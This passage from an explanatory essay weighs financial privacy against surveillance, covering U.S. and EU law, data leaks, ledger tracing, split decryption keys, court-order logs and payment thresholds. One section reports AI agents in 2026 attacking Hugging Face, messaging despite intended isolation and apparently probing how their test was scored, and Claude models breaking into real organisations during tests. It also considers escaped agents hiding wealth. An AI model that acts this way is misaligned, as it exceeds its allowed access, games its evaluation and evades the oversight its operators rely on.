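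Authenticated delegation is a proposal to extend the login standards that already let a calendar app read someone's airline bookings. The full scheme adds a signed record of what an agent may do, and login providers and shops would need to adopt it. IDs for every running copy of an AI system, and certificates of how much a person supervises it, are still mostly proposals.

UTT, a prototype for anonymous payments with spending limits, processed almost 1,000 payments a second in tests, which suggests that speed isn't the main obstacle. Somebody would have to set the limit, register users and persuade people to keep their money in the system when they could use Railgun or an ordinary stablecoin without such a limit.

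## Who should be able to look at private transactions

UTT and similar systems can keep small payments private, but somebody has to decide who may see the large ones, and on what grounds. For ordinary bank accounts, legislators and judges decided this long ago. The bank sees every payment, and in the United States officials can usually get its records without the warrant they would need to search the customer's house.

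### What the law allows now

The main American precedent is *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which investigators had obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, didn't cover these records. He had given the information to the banks voluntarily, so he couldn't reasonably expect it to stay private. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine. A 1978 law often entitles customers to notice before a federal agency gets their bank records, but it makes an exception for suspicious-activity reports.

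Courts have applied the doctrine to cryptocurrency exchanges too. The IRS, the American tax agency, made Coinbase hand over transaction records on more than 14,000 customers, according to PYMNTS's *Supreme Court Won’t Weigh in on Coinbase-IRS Dispute*. One of them, James Harper, sued. In *Harper v. Werfel*, a federal appeals court held that he had no constitutionally protected interest in the exchange's records. In June 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, according to Accounting Today's *SCOTUS rebuffs bid to protect Coinbase user data from IRS*.

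A year later, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine, but not for banks. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had no suspect, so they got a warrant that required Google to disclose which phones had been nearby. The justices ruled six to three that taking this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though Google held it. The majority reasoned that location data is extremely revealing and that people who use phones don't really choose to share it.

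Much the same could be said of payments. A card statement can reveal visits to a clinic, a church and a union office, and few people can manage without a bank account. But the majority repeated an earlier ruling's view that location data is "qualitatively different" from bank records, so *Miller* still stands. Privacy lawyers disagree about how long it will last, and TeachPrivacy published a 2026 blog post titled *Is the Fourth Amendment Third Party Doctrine Dead?*

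The next dispute, over "reverse" requests, may matter more for AI wealth. In a reverse request, a company must search all its records for users who match a description. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects litigation over these requests (*Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, 2026). Colorado's highest court has required a warrant before police could ask who had searched for certain words, while Pennsylvania's has not. A demand that a bank list every account that software seems to run would be a reverse request covering all the bank's customers.

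From 10 July 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will ban banks and cryptocurrency firms from keeping anonymous accounts. The ban also covers accounts that let customers hide their transactions, including through privacy coins, which are cryptocurrencies with private transactions. *Dangers of Ethereum Privacy* quotes the legislators' explanation that anonymity stops firms from tracing transfers and checking customers properly.

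The ban applies to firms, so someone could still keep a privacy coin in a self-hosted wallet but would struggle to sell it through a European exchange. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, wallet providers and smaller exchanges also expect to have to change what they offer.

Not all European officials favour permanent records. In April 2025 the EU's data protection board published draft guidance saying that blockchains must respect people's right to have their personal data erased. If a blockchain's designers made no provision for erasure, the board wrote, complying "may require deleting the whole blockchain". A participant in the same forum thread called this nonsense, since nobody can delete Ethereum. Under the guidance, though, a public ledger that helps the police trace money can still conflict with privacy law.

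American policy has become friendlier to privacy. A January 2025 executive order made it official policy to protect people's ability to hold their own cryptocurrency. *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets*, a March 2026 report to Congress from the U.S. Treasury, accepts that people lawfully use mixers to keep their wealth, business payments or donations off a public ledger. The Treasury proposed extra reporting on transactions that involve mixers in 2023, but it hadn't finished the rule when the report came out. Mixers that take custody of users' money must still register, keep records and report suspicious activity.

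The report says little about self-hosted wallets. It mentions that North Korean hackers collect stolen money in them, where officials have few chances to intercept it. It leaves Congress to decide which participants in decentralised finance, if any, should have anti-money-laundering duties.

Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, thinks this leaves a serious gap. It argues that criminals go where controls are weakest, and that a law covering banks but not clearly covering mixers or self-hosted wallets has given them a way to launder money. Coin Center, an advocacy group for cryptocurrency users, welcomes Treasury's report in *Treasury’s GENIUS report is encouraging* but calls for more attention to privacy in digital identity.

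### Do the records leak?

Buterin assumes that someone will eventually leak or misuse any information that is collected. The best-known leak of suspicious-activity reports came from a senior adviser at FinCEN, who gave more than 2,100 of them to BuzzFeed News. The reports covered over $2 trillion in payments. BuzzFeed and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published their findings in September 2020, and a judge later sentenced the adviser to six months in prison.

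She leaked fewer than one in 5,000 of the reports that banks filed between 2011 and 2017. The public arguably benefited, because the articles showed that large banks had kept moving money they considered suspicious. The leak was worse for the people in the reports, since many of them had never been charged with a crime.

The Coinbase breach did more obvious harm. Criminals bribed support staff outside the United States to copy customers' records, which included home addresses, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories. Coinbase had collected much of this data because KYC rules required it to. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same amount as a reward for information, and estimated that the breach would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

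Government databases leak too. An IRS contractor, Charles Littlejohn, gave journalists the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of the richest Americans, and received a five-year prison sentence in 2024. The IRS later notified more than 400,000 taxpayers, most of them businesses, that he had taken their data.

These cases show that leaks happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many databases have stayed secure or leaked unnoticed. Even a small risk adds up, though. If a database has a chance $q$ of leaking in any year, the chance that it leaks at least once in $n$ years is:

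$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If a payment record has a 2% chance of leaking each year, which is a guess, its chance of having leaked is about 10% after five years, 33% after 20 and 64% after 50. A rule that forced agencies to delete old records would therefore help a lot without stopping them from investigating recent crimes, though it wouldn't remove records from a public blockchain, which never deletes anything.

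Access to financial records can be abused without a leak. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers against lorry drivers blockading Ottawa in protest at Covid rules. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million, without needing a court order. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the government's use of the powers was unreasonable, and an appeals court upheld his decision in January 2026. Both rulings came long after the banks had released the money.

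A Nigerian court approved the freezing of 20 accounts linked to the 2020 protests against police brutality. Russian courts have convicted dozens of people for donations, some of only a few dollars, to opposition leader Alexei Navalny's foundation, which the government had banned as extremist. A code on donors' bank statements helped investigators find them. Private payments would have protected these donors, but a law requiring a judge's approval might not have.

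When companies store records, the police also ask for them. Google received 982 warrants like the one in *Chatrie* in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it began storing users' location histories on their own phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. D/acc supporters like this kind of fix because it leaves no central store to search or steal. However, the police may fail to catch robbers they would have found with these warrants.

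According to Coin Center's *Congress wants answers on agency surveillance of Americans’ bank accounts*, some members of Congress say the Justice Department has used the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders, to have some financial accounts monitored in real time, which Congress never explicitly authorised. They have asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to investigate.

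### What open ledgers have caught

Defenders of open records can also cite successful investigations. In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. He laundered some of it through mixers and darknet markets, but the ledger was public, and investigators followed the coins for years. They traced some to exchange accounts and identified a suspect, Ilya Lichtenstein. They got a warrant for his online storage and found a file with the keys to more than 2,000 addresses. In 2022 they seized about 94,000 bitcoin, worth $3.6 billion at the time.

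Investigators used the open ledger to identify Lichtenstein as a suspect, then recovered the money with a warrant. If the ledger had been private, they might never have had a suspect to name in a warrant application.

Tracing worked much less well after North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said about 69% of the money was still traceable and 28% had "gone dark", but less than 4% was frozen. Investigators could follow most of the money but couldn't recover it, because the thieves moved it quickly and were beyond the reach of the police.

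The U.S. Treasury wants Congress to consider a "hold law" that would protect firms from legal claims if they briefly hold suspicious digital assets while they investigate. This would help firms stop stolen money when they detect it. However, it depends on firms being able to see where money came from, and a mistaken hold would lock up an innocent customer's money.

### A target for the AI it watches

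The worry that a hostile AI could exploit a central record of everyone's payments looks more realistic after the events of 2026.

METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the developers had meant to isolate them from one another. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that misconfigured tests at Anthropic had led to break-ins at three real organisations. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

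None of these agents is known to have sought money or financial records. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to work out how their test was scored. The cases are therefore evidence of the agents' abilities, but not of any plan to hide wealth. They also don't show that a tax agency or central bank would be as easy to break into.

Financial authorities have had security breaches, though. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large American banks, disclosed that intruders had been reading its staff's emails. Bloomberg reported that they had access to about 150,000 messages and had been in the system for more than a year. An AI agent could presumably exploit the same weakness.

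People who want AI wealth tracked have a good reply. If governments keep no payment records, a hostile AI doesn't need to break into anything to stay hidden. The possible outcomes look like this:

| | The AI can't break into government systems | The AI can break in |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps a central payment record | Officials may find the AI's money | The AI reads everyone's payments and may hide its own |
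| Government keeps no such record | The AI's money stays hidden | The AI's money stays hidden, but it learns much less about everyone else |

A central record therefore helps only against an AI that has money worth finding but can't hack into the record. How common such AIs will be depends on whether AIs become good at earning money before they become good at hacking. So far the opposite seems to have happened, since agents have broken into several organisations in 2026 but none is known to have built up a fortune of its own. If that order holds, an AI with enough money to matter would probably already be able to hack the record.

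The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, were a leading company's own models, running in large numbers on its computers. A program that one developer abandoned on a rented server would probably be much less capable, and a record might catch thousands of such programs even if it never caught the most dangerous one.

Governments could also leave payment records with individual banks, as most do now. An intruder would then have to break into many banks to see everything, but an investigator would also need records from many banks to add up one AI's holdings.

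### Splitting the key among five holders

Cryptography can allow some access to private payments without creating a readable central record. Each payment carries an encrypted copy of its details and a zero-knowledge proof that the copy is accurate. Several authorities each hold part of the decryption key, and enough of them must cooperate to decrypt the copy.

The method for splitting a key dates from 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir published it. Suppose the secret is 12, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The designer picks a curve that has the value 12 at $x = 0$, such as:

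$$f(x) = 12 + 3x + 2x^2$$

The five holders receive the values at $x = 1$ to $x = 5$, which are 17, 26, 39, 56 and 77. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so three holders can work out the curve and read the secret, which is its value at zero. Two holders learn nothing about the secret, because 17 and 26 alone fit a secret of 10 as well as they fit 12. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

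In a good design, the full key never exists in one place, even when it is in use. The holders create their shares jointly, and when they agree to open a payment, each applies its own share only to that payment. Combining three of these partial results reveals that payment but no others.

Suppose the five holders are a senior court, the financial-crime agency, the data protection regulator, a civil liberties group and a foreign court. Any three can read a payment, so abuse requires three to collude. Of the ten possible groups of three, the most worrying is the court, the agency and the regulator, because one government might pressure all of them. If only two of the five answered to the same government, that government would need the help of a holder outside its control.

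Any three can also block a lawful request, since only two would remain. If the civil liberties group, the regulator and the foreign court all refused to open payments on principle, the system would never help an investigation. In general, if $n$ holders exist and $k$ must cooperate, secret reading takes $k$ colluding holders, and blocking takes $n - k + 1$ refusals:

| Holders who must cooperate | Colluders needed to read payments secretly | Refusals needed to block a lawful request |
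|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Making abuse harder always makes obstruction easier by the same amount. Buterin's weekly signatures for AI hardware correspond to the bottom row, where a single refusal is enough, because he wants the machines to be easy to stop. For payments, requiring three of five holders is a reasonable compromise if the holders are independent.

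Independence also determines how well the key resists an intruder. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share to a hacker in some period, and these chances are independent, the chance that a hacker gets at least three shares is:

$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.9\%$$

That is far better than the 10% risk with a single holder. But if all five run the same software, one flaw could expose every share, and the risk goes back to about 10%. An AI that is good at finding software flaws would be well suited to exploit this, so the holders should use different software, hardware and staff. The internet's address system has used split control since 2010. Its most important signing key can only be used when at least three of seven designated volunteers attend a ceremony.

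### A court order and a public log

Splitting the key doesn't settle when the holders should use it. One answer is to open a payment only on a court's order, and to record every order publicly. It could work like this:

1. An investigator persuades a judge that there is good reason to suspect a particular payment or wallet.
2. The court adds an entry to a public log that nobody can alter. The entry gives the type of offence and the number of payments, along with a hash of the order, but no names.
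3. Each key holder checks the order against the log and applies its share to those payments.
4. The investigator combines three partial results and reads the details.
5. After a fixed time, perhaps a year, the court publishes the order or tells the people whose payments it opened.

In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues at MIT proposed a similar log for secret surveillance orders. The log would let the public see growth like that in Google's warrants as it happened. It records only official use, so it can check officials who use the procedure too often, but three colluding holders could open payments with their own software and leave no entry.

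The order could also reveal information in stages. In *Chatrie*, Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 phones, then more data on nine, and finally three names. An investigator might see the amounts first, then which payments are linked, and then the names. Justice Jackson objected that the police could reach the later stages without returning to a judge, so a payment system should require new approval at each stage.

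The main weakness of court orders is that they are slow. A thief might pass money through 50 addresses in an afternoon. If investigators needed a separate order for each address, and each order took two days, they would need 100 days to trace the money. A judge could issue one order covering every transaction that descends from the stolen coins, but that order would also expose shops and strangers whom the thief had paid.

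In *Dangers of Ethereum Privacy*, one participant suggests that the network's users could vote on whether to comply with court requests from reasonably democratic countries. The original poster replies that the network would then need a compliance department of 50 to 100 or more well-paid people, many of them former regulators, who might gradually take control. He thinks governments would respond with more regulation if users voted against the department's advice.

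Many blockchain projects give people votes in proportion to the coins they hold, so a rich AI could vote against revealing its own payments or buy other people's votes.

An order also needs a legal basis, and if an AI earns its money lawfully, there is no crime to investigate. A legislature would have to add a new ground, such as strong evidence that nobody controls the program using a wallet. That could work if a company reported an escaped agent and identified its wallet, but it wouldn't help find an AI that nobody had noticed.

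### Alerts above a threshold

Alerts could reveal large payments automatically, without waiting for a suspect. With each payment of amount $w$, the payer's software would attach an encrypted message $e$ and prove that:

$$w \leq T \quad \text{or} \quad e = \text{Enc}(\text{payer}, \text{recipient}, w)$$

Here $T$ is the threshold, and $\text{Enc}$ means encryption with the authority's key. The proof shows that at least one of these is true without revealing which. For a small payment, the software encrypts meaningless data instead, so outsiders can't tell which payments are large. Only the authority can tell, and it learns nothing about payments below the threshold except that they are below it.

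Someone could avoid a $10,000 threshold by splitting up a payment, for example by moving $1 million in 101 payments of just under $10,000. To stop this, the system would have to add up each person's payments privately, as UTT does. Even then, an AI could spread the money over many rented credentials.

The harder problem is that somebody can change the rule. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photos against a list of known child abuse images. It used split keys so that Apple could read nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Critics pointed out that a government could demand that Apple add other images to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. With payments, lowering a threshold from $1 million to $1,000 would mean changing one number.

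Inflation can also lower a threshold's real value without anybody changing it. American regulators set the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions in the early 1970s and left it there for more than 50 years, during which it lost over 80% of that value. Legislators could prevent this by tying the threshold to prices, and designers could require four of the five key holders to approve any other reduction.

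### Is a split key still a backdoor?

Many security experts would call all these designs backdoors, deliberate weaknesses that let someone get around encryption. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson and fourteen other specialists argued that giving the police special access to encrypted data would create weaknesses that criminals and hostile states could exploit. The roadmap in *Ethereum Privacy* likewise calls for unconditional privacy.

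Two past cases give them some support. In 1993 the American government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the government decrypt them. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key, so neither could listen alone. The following year, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. This didn't require collusion or a stolen key, because the flaw was in another part of the design. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and, at some of them, reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

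Supporters of split keys can answer that the objection depends on what people use now. Coinbase can already see its customers' transactions, and a bribed employee can copy the records. If a split key replaced that access, an attacker would need to corrupt three institutions instead of one employee. But people who already use Zcash's private transactions would clearly lose privacy. The answer therefore works only if governments accept split keys in place of some existing monitoring, because adding them on top would give users a new risk without removing any.

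Designers can also limit what a stolen key would reveal. Suppose the five holders create a new key every month and destroy their shares of it after five years. Reading a month's payments takes three shares, so if three holders destroy theirs, the other two can never read that month's payments, even if a hostile government later seizes their computers.

Another option is to have no shared key. Users would hold viewing keys to their own payments, and a court could order a suspect to hand one over or face jail. This avoids creating a master key that someone could steal, and it is close to how courts already obtain private papers. But a court can't jail an AI agent, and if the agent alone holds the keys to its wallet, there may be no person who can obey the order. The design that best answers the objection to backdoors would then fail in the case that most concerns people who fear AI wealth.

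Like the private proofs in the previous section, split keys are easy to avoid unless exchanges and large sellers refuse money from systems without them. The EU's rules will be an early test of how much pressure regulated firms can apply, because privacy coins without such a key should become harder to sell in Europe from July 2027.
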